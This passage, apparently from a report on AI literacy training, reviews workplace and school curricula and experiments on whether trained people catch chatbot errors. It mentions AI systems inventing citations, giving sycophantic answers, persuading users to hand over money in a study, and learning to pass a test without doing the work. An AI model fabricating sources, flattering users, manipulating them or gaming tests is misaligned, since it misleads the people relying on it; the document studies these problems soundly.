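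Employers and pollsters more often measure adoption. Gallup tracks how often people use AI at work, how comfortable they are with it, and how far managers support it. Frequent use is nearly twice as common among employees whose managers actively encourage AI, and the belief that AI lets them work to their strengths is seven times as common. In a related analysis, Gallup associates role-specific training and guidelines on responsible use with higher adoption, but it measures the guidelines' success by how much people use AI, not by whether they follow the guidelines. None of these measures would have detected the problem at Deloitte, where the team used AI readily.

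Trainees' opinions of a course are not a much better guide. In CybSafe's 2025 survey, 83% of people who had taken security training called it useful, but fewer than half said it had changed their behaviour.

### A questionnaire that missed the learning

An employer that wants to measure knowledge can use one of the general AI literacy tests that researchers have published. Carnegie Mellon University researchers tried this on a robotics course for the US Navy (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*). They gave two groups of 13 trainees six short modules on working with AI systems, which included practice in a simulated environment and lessons on how to recognise when a system has failed. The trainees improved clearly on short quizzes about each module, but neither group improved significantly on the general test. The evidence from the first group is thin,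 because the paper gives both 3 and 12 as the number who took the general test afterwards.

The test showed no gain partly because some of its questions were poorly chosen. One asked which of four research fields is a branch of AI, which a sailor doesn't need to know to operate an AI system safely. Another assumed that irony can be used to identify a machine, which stopped being true some years ago. Bogart and colleagues replaced many of the questions for the second group, but the test still showed no gain.

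Trainees did worse after the course than before on one of the researchers' own new questions. Their most common "wrong" answer was that the worst problem with an AI whose workings nobody can see is that people may trust it without question, which is a fair description of automation bias. The researchers decided that the answer was plausible and removed the question, but an employer looking only at total scores would have marked the trainees down for giving it.

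Bogart and colleagues had better results with a set of scenarios. In one, an AI system's predictions of aircraft landing gear failures are compared with engineers' reports that are too vague to be useful, and trainees have to work out how this affects the system. Scenario scores had a correlation of 0.70 with how well people explained their own decisions in a practical exercise (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.24 for the revised general test. For a task in which people trained an image-recognition model, the correlations were 0.61 for the scenarios and 0.43 for the general test. For collecting a set of images, the general test did better, at 0.51 against 0.39.

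Those figures come from only ten people. With a sample that small, the true value behind a correlation of 0.61 could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9, so the scenarios' advantage could be luck. The researchers also gave the scenario test only once, after the course, so it can't show whether anyone learned anything. Training an image recogniser is also very different from checking a letter written by a chatbot. The study gives employers good reason to distrust an off-the-shelf questionnaire but less reason to trust scenarios.

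Still, the idea of testing people on their own kind of work is easy to apply. A consulting firm could give staff a draft with 40 footnotes, four of them false, and an hour with a library catalogue. It would count the false footnotes they found and the genuine ones they wrongly struck out, because a reviewer who rejects everything is no help. KPMG's experience raises the question of whether to allow AI in such a test. If staff may use AI to check footnotes at work, they should probably be allowed to use it in the test too, so the firm learns how well they check in practice.

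### The employers' case for learning by use

Employers have a serious argument for teaching productivity first. People who use a chatbot every day on work they know well see where it fails, and they probably remember those failures longer than a warning on a slide. A tax accountant who asks for the threshold on a familiar allowance and gets last year's figure learns more about out-of-date answers than a general lesson would teach. On this view, a workshop on drafting client letters also teaches the tool's limits, so separate risk training is partly redundant.

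The Navy course gives this some support, since its trainees learned by running AI systems and did better on the module quizzes afterwards. But they practised on exercises designed by their instructors, which included lessons on recognising failure. In ordinary work, people learn from an error only if they find out about it. A broken spreadsheet formula produces an error message at once, but a false footnote looks like the true ones around it. The Deloitte team found out about theirs from a journalist, seven weeks after finishing the report, and until then they would have had reason to think the tool handled citations well.

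The argument is therefore strongest for errors that show up quickly and for staff who know the subject, and weakest for new staff. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should teach people to review AI output as if an intern or a new hire had prepared it. That is a good rule for deciding how much to check, though an intern who can't find a source will usually leave a gap or ask, whereas a chatbot may invent one. It also depends on the reviewer having more experience than an intern, and interns use chatbots too.

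A Wall Street Journal report carried in July by the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) describes a camp where KPMG interns went on a treasure hunt and worked through a fraud case, as part of an effort to teach accountants to think critically. Solving a fraud case is good practice in doubting a plausible document, and most AI courses stay closer to prompting. KPMG could test whether interns who solve the case later catch more of a chatbot's errors.

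Gallup found that guidelines on responsible use go along with more use of AI, which is somewhat reassuring for employers who worry that talking about errors will discourage staff from using it. The guidelines may not be the cause, since well-run firms may both issue guidelines and use AI more, but nothing in Gallup's data suggests that guidelines discourage use.

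## What schools teach pupils and teachers

Schools have years to teach AI literacy, while an employer gets perhaps an hour with staff who have deadlines. Schools also have teachers who can hand out a flawed text, watch what pupils do with it and mark the result, which most of the company courses lack. Pupils need these lessons early. In a 2025 survey by Google and Livity, 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools for learning and creative work at least a few times a week, according to the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the main international framework.

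### The OECD and European Union framework

That framework, known as AILit, describes what pupils in primary and secondary school should know about AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission released a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. In between they collected comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. No school has to follow it. The draft had 22 competences, and the AILit Framework now has 19, in four domains:

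- Engage with AI (seven competences): recognising AI, judging its output, and understanding its effects on people and the environment.
- Create with AI (four): using AI to develop one's own ideas, and respecting other people's work.
- Manage AI (four): deciding which parts of a task to give to AI, and keeping watch over it.
- Shape AI (four): examining how AI systems work and how to improve them.

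Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and each level has a classroom activity, for 57 in all. Many of the activities need no AI tool, so schools without enough laptops can still use them.

The framework distinguishes AI literacy from skill with AI tools. According to the OECD and European Union, using these tools does not by itself build the competences the framework describes. This contradicts the employers' argument that people learn a chatbot's limits by using it every day. The framework offers no experimental evidence on this question, but its activities show what teachers can add to ordinary use.

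The best example is the third competence under Engage with AI, deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output. At the intermediate level, pupils plan a day out for a tourist in their home town. The teacher gives them restaurant tips from an AI, and they use other sources to find out which are out of date, inaccurate or invented. The US Labor Department's text-message course has a similar restaurant challenge, but here a teacher who knows the errors can see which groups found them. At the advanced level, pupils compare several AI accounts of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

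The table shows which topics on the ten-item checklist appear in the 19 competences and the skills that go with them.

| Topic | In the framework | Closest classroom activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabricated output | Listed | Check AI restaurant tips against other sources |
| 2. Sycophancy | Listed as "overly-agreeable responses" | Study chatbot screenshots for features that keep people using the app |
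| 3. Bias | Listed | Explore why facial recognition works differently for different groups |
| 4. Agents and prompt injection | Not listed | None |
| 5. Deceptive models | Not listed | None |
| 6. Checking an output | Listed | Test AI accounts of a historical event against trusted sources |
| 7. Automation bias | Partly: how AI suggestions affect one's own decisions | Brainstorm alone, then see the AI's ideas and discuss their influence |
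| 8. Stopping, overriding, reporting | Partly: overriding, but not reporting | Watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should overrule them |
| 9. Confidential data | Listed among the skills | Weigh discounts against privacy when a tool uses browsing history |
| 10. Deceptive or unlawful use | Listed, chiefly copyright and giving credit | Find the school's rules on crediting AI |

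Covering six topics in full and two in part is more than either the Labor Department's framework or the Skills England benchmark does. More importantly, several of the activities would count as practice if a teacher ran them well.

The framework covers sycophancy, which the American and British government documents leave out. One activity presents it as a trick to hold attention, like the "streak" counts that reward people for opening an app every day. That fairly explains why a company might tolerate sycophancy, but pupils also need to see that an agreeable answer can be wrong. Another activity, on feedback, already has the right format for this. Pupils compare an AI's replies to two versions of a prompt and explain which version got the more useful reply. If the second version contained a false assumption, for example that a weak essay had already won a prize, the same ten-minute activity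 would teach them to distrust praise.

The activity for automation bias would also be very good with a small change. Pupils write down their own ideas before they see the AI's, then discuss how the AI's ideas affected their confidence. Because brainstorming has no wrong answers, they can't find out whether the AI misled them. Ten arithmetic problems with AI answers, two of them wrong, would show them.

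#### Agents and language about AI

The framework's clearest omission is AI agents. It came out in June 2026, when AI tools could already carry out long tasks by themselves, but its closest activity has pupils watching a car. One advanced competence would transfer well to supervising agents. Pupils working on a publicity campaign set checkpoints, pause to compare the AI's work with their goals, and change who does what when something goes wrong. But an agent's work can be harder to check than slogans and pictures, because the agent may have altered a file that nobody opens.

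Under the second competence in Engage with AI, pupils replace phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands" with more accurate ones and learn that AI has no intentions. This is useful for pupils who use AI companions, which are chatbots built for personal conversation. The OECD and European Union cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used them and some had chosen one over a person for a serious talk. The ten-item checklist has no entry for emotional dependence, which matters more for lonely teenagers than for adults at work.

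But teaching pupils that a program intends nothing could give them the wrong idea about deceptive models, because they might conclude that a program can mislead people only by accident. An AI system rewarded for passing a test can learn to pass without doing the work, even if it intends nothing. The framework's list of knowledge includes the fact that some systems improve by trial and error guided by rewards, and a teacher could add the rest of this explanation in one sentence.

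### What PISA 2029 will measure

The OECD also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, which will include media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. ACER, the Australian research body in charge of delivering the test, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part in PISA that year. The test will provide a measurement of what people can do that doesn't come from whoever taught them, which the company and government courses mostly lack.

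*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) contains the first draft of the test plan. It names five competences: access and use; analyse and evaluate; participate and collaborate; create; and reflect and act ethically and responsibly. The last applies to all the others. Pupils will work in a simulated online environment. In the sample task, they receive instructions through a chat tool, open a news page in a browser, search in a new tab using their own keywords, and compare the pages they find. This is the lateral reading that the US Commerce Department's course describes. The test will also include exchanges with a chatbot.

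PISA will draw on the school framework but not test it directly. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues describe the framework as informing the AI part of the test, while the test as a whole covers media more broadly, from news sites to social platforms. A pupil could therefore do well by spotting a slanted headline and still be poor at finding an error in an AI's summary. The PISA reading test may come closer to measuring that second skill, because it will include AI-generated texts and covers finding conflicts between texts and confirming information across several of them. Checking a chatbot's summary of a contract against the contract takes much the same skill.

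The results will also be hard to trace to teaching. According to the draft itself, pupils can't think critically about media or AI without fluent reading and a solid grounding in mathematics and science, so countries with strong readers will probably score well whether or not their schools taught lessons on AI. There will be no earlier scores for comparison. And pupils who know they are being tested on critical judgement will look harder for false claims than they would when rushing to finish an essay at home. PISA can still show which errors most 15-year-olds miss, which would help teachers decide what to practise. Experiments are needed to find out whether lessons make pupils better at catching errors, and researchers have run some in Estonian and French classrooms.

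### China's compulsory lessons

In a November 2024 notice, China's education ministry said the purpose of AI lessons was to build "a talent reserve" for the economy, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Two national guides followed in May 2025, one on teaching about AI and the other on using generative AI in schools. The first guide sets out stages, from simple technologies such as voice recognition and image classification in primary school to practical innovation later, according to CGTN's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025).

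That autumn, Beijing became the first provincial-level region to make the lessons compulsory. Schools must teach at least eight class hours a year, either as a separate course or within subjects such as information technology, as Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025) reported. At 40 minutes a lesson, each year's teaching lasts more than four times as long as the Labor Department's whole text-message course. Yang's *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (2025) lists three areas in the city's curriculum: awareness of AI, its application, and ethics and social responsibility. If schools taught only the minimum hours and divided them equally, ethics would get fewer than three lessons a year.

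*北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育*, Huang and Li's press report on the launch of AI education in more than 1,400 Beijing schools, describes 160 sets of materials, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and an activity sheet. In one class, ten- and eleven-year-olds pulled faces at a camera while an AI labelled them happy, surprised or angry, and the teacher talked about using AI safely. Middle-school pupils try training a model, and high-school pupils write programs such as a face-recognition check-in. Xinhua's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* (2025) reports that sixth-graders at another school built an agent that could converse as Qian Xuesen, the late founder of China's space program.

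Children who build an agent at eleven or twelve go further with the technology than the adult courses in Washington or London do. Both lessons could also teach the technology's limits. A pupil can fake an angry face and watch the label change, which shows that the system detects expressions, not feelings. The sixth-graders could ask their Qian agent about his school days, check the answers against a biography, and very likely find invented details. The press reports focus on pupils' enthusiasm and creativity, so it is unclear how often teachers include these checks.

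#### Rules for generative AI

The second guide, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), mostly sets rules for what pupils and teachers may do with AI. Primary pupils may not use open-ended generation tools on their own, though teachers may use them in class. Middle-school pupils may analyse the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent", and high-school pupils may explore how the technology works. Local authorities are to keep a list of tools that schools may use, and any use must protect personal data. Pupils may not copy AI output as homework or exam answers, according to *Prohibit AI ghostwriting for homework* (2025) by the news aggregator GMT8 Press.

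A ban and an approved list protect young children better than a lesson would, since a seven-year-old who can't open a chatbot alone can't tell it the family's address. But a pupil who first works alone with a chatbot at 13 has had little chance to misjudge one while a teacher supervised, unless the primary teacher used the classroom demonstrations for that.

The guide includes oversight, but much of it is for adults. School managers must strengthen human review and stop using AI outputs directly as conclusions in assessments. They should also watch for bias against disadvantaged groups. AI tutoring for areas short of teachers should pass complex questions to a person. But the guide also has teachers using AI to grade homework and produce reports on each pupil, and these rules don't specify how many essays a teacher should reread after AI has graded 50.

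The Chinese and European documents differ on whether pupils should turn to AI for emotional support. The Chinese guide lists mental health as a typical use and allows pupils, guided by teachers and parents, to confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over schoolwork and receive comfort from it. The OECD and European Union treat such attachment as a danger to a developing brain. Supervision makes the Chinese approach more defensible than letting a teenager use a companion app alone, but neither document reports a trial showing which approach is better for pupils.

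### Training the teachers

All these lessons depend on teachers who can find the errors themselves. The OECD and European Union report that, in the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, almost 40% had received some training on AI, about one in three used it, and three in four felt they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. In half of the school systems, teachers who had taken training were less likely to report a strong need for more.

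That last finding is only somewhat encouraging, because it measures how prepared teachers feel. An afternoon spent generating worksheets could leave a teacher feeling prepared without any practice in spotting errors in them, such as a question with no correct answer. The figures cover AI training in general, so they don't show how many teachers learned about AI's risks. The framework recommends that training cover teaching methods and ethical reflection as well as the use of tools, which suggests that its expert group saw a lot of training that covered only tools.

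China's Ministry of Education plans to test teachers on AI. Its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (April 2026) provides for national AI literacy standards for teachers, encourages large-scale assessments based on realistic situations, and adds AI to the teacher qualifying examination. No other program described so far has proposed to assess its instructors. The tests' value depends on the standards, however, because an exam on preparing lessons with AI would reward fluent use and could leave out checking the output.

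In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a US teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million raised from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. If that were the whole budget, it would come to less than $60 a teacher, which might pay for a workshop but probably not for follow-up classroom visits. Like the UK's, its main target is the number of people trained.

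The British critics' objection to courses from AI suppliers is stronger here, because each teacher passes the habits on to a class every year. The union's answer is that teachers should have a say in how AI enters schools, and that having their own academy gives them that say. This is a reasonable answer on control, but it would be more convincing if the academy published its session materials. Outsiders could then see whether a workshop on lesson planning includes a plan with a mistake in it, or a task that teachers should do themselves.

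Companies and industry-linked groups were also involved in the European framework. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, managed the project and its drafting, and one member of the expert group worked for the computer maker Lenovo until leaving the group in March 2025. The framework still contains more on refusing AI than any of the adult programs. Rowe describes choosing not to use AI as a "responsible and informed choice", and in one activity pupils walk to corners of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" and defend their position. So industry involvement doesn't always remove lessons on refusing AI, though in this case 2,000 other people also commented on the draft.

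### Ethics, cheating and privacy against oversight

The European framework for schools covers both AI's place in society and checking AI's work. By a rough count, seven of its 19 competences are mainly about influence, fairness, energy use, copyright or social benefit. Three are directly about whether to use AI, whether to accept its output and when to step in.

The claim that the framework teaches only productivity is mostly wrong. However, only two of the 57 activities send pupils to their school's rules on AI, and one has them weigh a privacy risk. None has them decide what to leave out of a prompt, although the list of skills includes knowing which information to share. The activities could cover privacy more fully.

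The worry better fits the Chinese guide on generative AI, which has limits by age, approved tools and a reported ban on copying. CSET's introduction to the translation describes this guide as aimed at good use and at avoiding harms such as plagiarism, while the other guide is meant to raise AI literacy. Beijing's lessons may therefore teach more about checking than the rules suggest.

Lessons on AI and society help teach oversight. A pupil who studies why facial recognition works less well for some groups learns to question a system that other people will use on them, which practice with restaurant tips does not teach. But finding the wrong date in a summary is a different skill, and a 16-year-old who starts an office job in the summer will need it in the first week.

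Teachers will decide the balance, because the OECD and European Union accept that nobody can teach every competence in the same depth and encourage teachers to choose. A teacher short of time could pick image generation, a poster about AI myths and a debate on copyright, all from the framework. Having pupils check an AI's history essay against the sources takes longer to prepare, because somebody first has to find the essay's errors.

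## Experiments on whether trained people catch AI errors

Researchers who test AI training first collect AI answers that they know to be right and others that they know to be wrong, which is slow work. They then mix the answers and record which ones people accept. If trained people accept fewer of the wrong answers than untrained people do, the training may have worked.

Training may also have only made people suspicious, since someone who rejects every answer will never accept a wrong one. A good experiment therefore measures both over-reliance (the share of wrong advice that people accept) and under-reliance (the share of right advice that they reject), and compares a trained group with an untrained one. Few experiments do all of this, and the clearest example is very small.

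### A four-minute text in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Each pupil solved eight maths puzzles online. A screenshot below each puzzle showed ChatGPT's answer and working, which were right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Before starting, 19 pupils read a text on how ChatGPT predicts words, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. It took them an average of 4.3 minutes to read. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took them less than a minute. The longer text is much like the first two days of the US Labor Department's text-message course, and would rate as *explained* on the checklist.

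Pupils who had read it accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

The mistakes were not especially subtle. In a puzzle about faulty scales, for example, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. Pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, so a person who notices that an AI is wrong may still need help.

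#### What the extra suspicion cost

A sound decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The pupils who read the training text accepted 63.2% of ChatGPT's right answers and rejected 51.3% of its wrong ones. Because ChatGPT was wrong exactly half the time, they made sound decisions in 57.2% of cases, the average of those two figures. The control group did slightly better, at 62.5%.

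The chatbots most people use are right far more than half the time, at least on routine questions. The fewer errors an AI makes, the more correct answers people lose by rejecting indiscriminately. The table applies the same acceptance rates to AIs with different error rates.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Sound decisions, trained pupils | Sound decisions, control group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 77% |
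| 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% (the experiment) | 57% | 63% |
| 71% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 53% | 48% |

Training improves decisions only if *w* times the fall in over-reliance is larger than (1 − *w*) times the rise in under-reliance, where *w* is the share of advice that is wrong. In Estonia, over-reliance fell by 7.2 points and under-reliance rose by 17.7, so the text would have improved decisions only if ChatGPT had been wrong on more than about 71% of the puzzles.

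This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. A clerk who distrusts a correct refund deadline loses two minutes looking it up, while a clerk who trusts a wrong one costs a customer the refund. Even so, if the AI errs 10% of the time, this text does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 22 times as damaging as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a citation in a court filing but not for a restaurant tip.

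These results come from 36 teenagers making eight decisions each, so they are more useful for illustrating how the sums work than for judging what AI literacy texts do. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the text's true effect on over-reliance could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, and the rise in under-reliance could be anywhere from two points to 33. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who read the text in under 30 seconds, which an employer can't do with staff who click through a module. After pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer, it was removed from their options, so anyone who rejected a right answer was bound to get that puzzle wrong, whereas in an office the same person might still have worked it out.

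Pupils who took longer over a decision accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Puppart and Aru take the first result as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But pupils who took longer seem to have been more doubtful in general, and it is unclear whether they judged the answers better.

#### Earlier texts that helped

The Estonian result conflicts with earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite. In 2021 Chiang and Yin found that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In 2024 Bo and colleagues found that reminders to verify an AI's answers reduced over-reliance.

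One possible explanation is the kind of AI used. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier studies used simulated systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. ChatGPT sets out its working in confident steps, which can impress readers in a way that a bare recommendation can't. Another is that the earlier texts suited their tests better, since a warning that an AI does badly on unfamiliar data tells people when to doubt it and a general list of limitations doesn't. The Estonian trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. It doesn't show that short texts never work, but it is a good reason to count how many right answers people rejected in any trial that seems to show a benefit.

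### Two hours of practice in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school that gave younger pupils more time and more to do. It began with how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils discussed faulty answers as a class and then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a starting prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory reply. They then tried it, judged the reply, and either revised the prompt or continued the conversation. This puts the workshop close to the *practised* level on the checklist, closer than any of the government courses.

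Two days later, 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The problems were on paper, so nobody could paste them whole into the chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, but pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
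| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The most impressive result is that trained pupils asked the chatbot follow-up questions about twice as often as untrained pupils after a poor prompt produced a thin answer. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They were not reliably less likely than the control group to accept good prompts, so the workshop doesn't seem to have produced the general suspicion seen in Estonia. Untrained pupils scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt with their own than on problems where they accepted one, but trained pupils scored no lower when they did this.

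The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, because the school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop. The classes may have differed in science ability, and Clerc and colleagues had no measure of that. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and the analysis excluded 19 more because they didn't finish all six problems. The gain was small, at one point out of 20. The study also covers only two days, so it can't show whether the habit lasts until the next term.

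A more important limit is that the experiment only tested bad answers caused by bad prompts, so asking again was the right response. Like the Labor Department's third lesson, it left out clear questions that get wrong answers. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that their workshop and test left out sycophancy, checking facts against outside sources, and deciding not to use AI at all.

Before the test, pupils in the study also rated their own attitudes to AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, and their general awareness of how they learn. These ratings had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01 and 0.04), and they didn't predict who would question a bad prompt either. Clerc and colleagues warn that nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group, so a better one might predict scores more accurately. Still, the result is a further reason to doubt evaluating courses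 by questionnaire, including through the skills surveys planned for the UK's AI Skills Hub.

### Training against flattery and persuasion

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether teaching people about sycophancy helps. The 60 participants were adults, aged 50 on average, with little experience of chatbots. They ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a hypothetical emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

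All 60 participants watched a video about AI literacy that introduced sycophancy. Of these, 28 also watched a video with general advice on writing prompts, and the other 32 watched one with strategies against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

The strategies changed the chatbot's replies but did not make the final rankings more accurate. After the training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong items in the positions the user had chosen, with odds about a quarter of those in the comparison group. But it repeated users' wrong items somewhere in its ranking as often as before. Users had brought their own errors into the conversation, and the more of them the chatbot repeated, the worse its advice and the final ranking were.

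Some of the apparent gain may not be real. On a related measure, the chatbot had agreed more closely at the start with the group that learned the strategies, so part of the fall could be a return to normal. The comparison group had also learned that chatbots flatter, so the experiment shows only what the strategies added to that warning. Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analysed how participants used the strategies. If most people agreed that they should keep their assumptions out of the prompt but typed in their ranking anyway, they may need practice more than a better-worded lesson.

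In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play the part of a language model in training. They guessed the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers, and picked whichever of two replies a human rater would prefer. They got feedback after each choice. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to donate to a real charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book one of the hotels it had marked as "featured".

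Among the 274 US adults in the analysis, the role-players had 42% lower odds of giving in. Odds differ from probability, so if half the control group gave in, about 37% of the role-players would have. The margin of error runs from a very large effect to almost none.

This experiment measured resistance to persuasion, which is not quite the same as catching errors. The main result counts refusing to donate to Save the Children as a success, as well as refusing the swindle, even though donating to the charity isn't a mistake. Fan and colleagues have some evidence that people weren't simply refusing everything. Among those who paid, role-players gave more to the charity than the control group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that gave no reason ($43 against $61). These subgroups are small, so the pattern is only a hint. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups,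 so lower trust alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Doctors with twenty hours of training

Most of the courses covered so far last between 20 minutes and a day, but in the summer of 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

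Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covers the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the score is an average over all six cases and the three with errors account for the whole gap, scores on those three fell by about 28 points each. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

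Doctors who had 20 hours of training were still misled by wrong advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken the training, and untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether the course was useless or helped a great deal.

The trial also had no group working without AI, which affects the claim in its title. A doctor who spots a flawed recommendation and works out the case alone will probably still score lower than a colleague who received the right diagnosis. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore come from losing good help rather than from being misled. Automation bias is the most likely reason for much of the gap, but the trial can't measure how much.

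*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a companion trial of 58 doctors, also all with AI training, who used either conventional resources alone or a chatbot as well. Doctors with the chatbot scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case. Doctors given flawed advice in the other trial scored 73.3%. The comparison between trials is loose because they tested different doctors, possibly on different cases, but it suggests that an AI with errors planted in half its answers may still have been better on average than no AI, though not necessarily for the patients in the affected half.

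In the companion trial, the chatbot working alone also beat the doctors who used it, by 11.5 points. The trained doctors therefore seem to have rejected or only partly followed some good advice. The paper concludes that the results underline a critical need for AI education. That may well be true, but this trial also had no untrained comparison group.

Long experience on the job may protect people from AI errors better than a course about AI, but it protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that a wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated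 correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions actually came from the researchers, who presented them as an AI product's, so the experiment shows how people respond to what they believe is AI advice, but its error rate isn't that of a real system.

### When the course teaches prompting

Much workplace training teaches people to get better output from AI, in the hope that they will also notice bad output. An early experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would get it wrong. The answer seemed clear from a spreadsheet, but a careful reading of interview notes pointed to a different one. About 84% of consultants working without AI got it right, compared with about 70%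 of those using GPT-4 and about 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a short training in prompting.

Today's models might well solve that particular problem, so the percentages are dated, but the lesson about people has held up better. The consultants with prompt training knew more about using the tool, but this did not help them see that it was wrong. The training may even have hurt, perhaps because an answer looks more reliable when the prompt was written according to the rules. The result applies only to this kind of task. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same research as finding that AI improved consultants' work on tasks within its abilities, and that workers struggled to tell which tasks those were.

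Farach and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ran a larger workplace experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. One group learned to treat Microsoft's Copilot as a "thought partner", through a comparison to a smart intern and guided practice in going back and forth with it. The other group learned the software's features. Each person then wrote a response to staff and customer concerns about AI. The best documents from the thought-partner group were somewhat better than the best from the other group. However, the thought-partner group worked in the afternoon and the other in the morning, so time of day could explain some of the difference.

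No one counted errors in those documents. The graders, mostly another AI model, scored how well each document understood the problem, how good its strategies were and how complete it was. In a separate exercise, pairs of employees had to put a named item or a number into every line of an action plan. This rule was meant to prevent vague writing, but a chatbot can satisfy it by inventing a number, and the scoring didn't cover whether the numbers were true. An employer who ran this experiment could see better documents without learning whether the training had made staff better at noticing the kind of errors Deloitte's reviewers missed.

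### How people check on their own

Training also has to change what people do in everyday use, when no researcher is asking them to judge an answer. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked AI users whether, why and how they check the results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. A quarter described comparing the answer with other sources, mostly through search engines and websites, and a few used another chatbot.

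These figures are self-reported, and the French pupils' ratings of themselves predicted nothing, so 75% is probably closer to an upper limit than an average. The reasons people gave are more useful than the figure. People who check AI answers often do so because they have had bad results from an AI before, or because somebody else will see the work. Those who don't check say the task is trivial or the answers are usually right. Some said that checking defeats the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

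About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that look plausible, which are the ones that cause trouble. Deloitte's consultants evidently saw nothing suspicious in the invented book. Kelley and colleagues make the same point about errors that are hard to detect.

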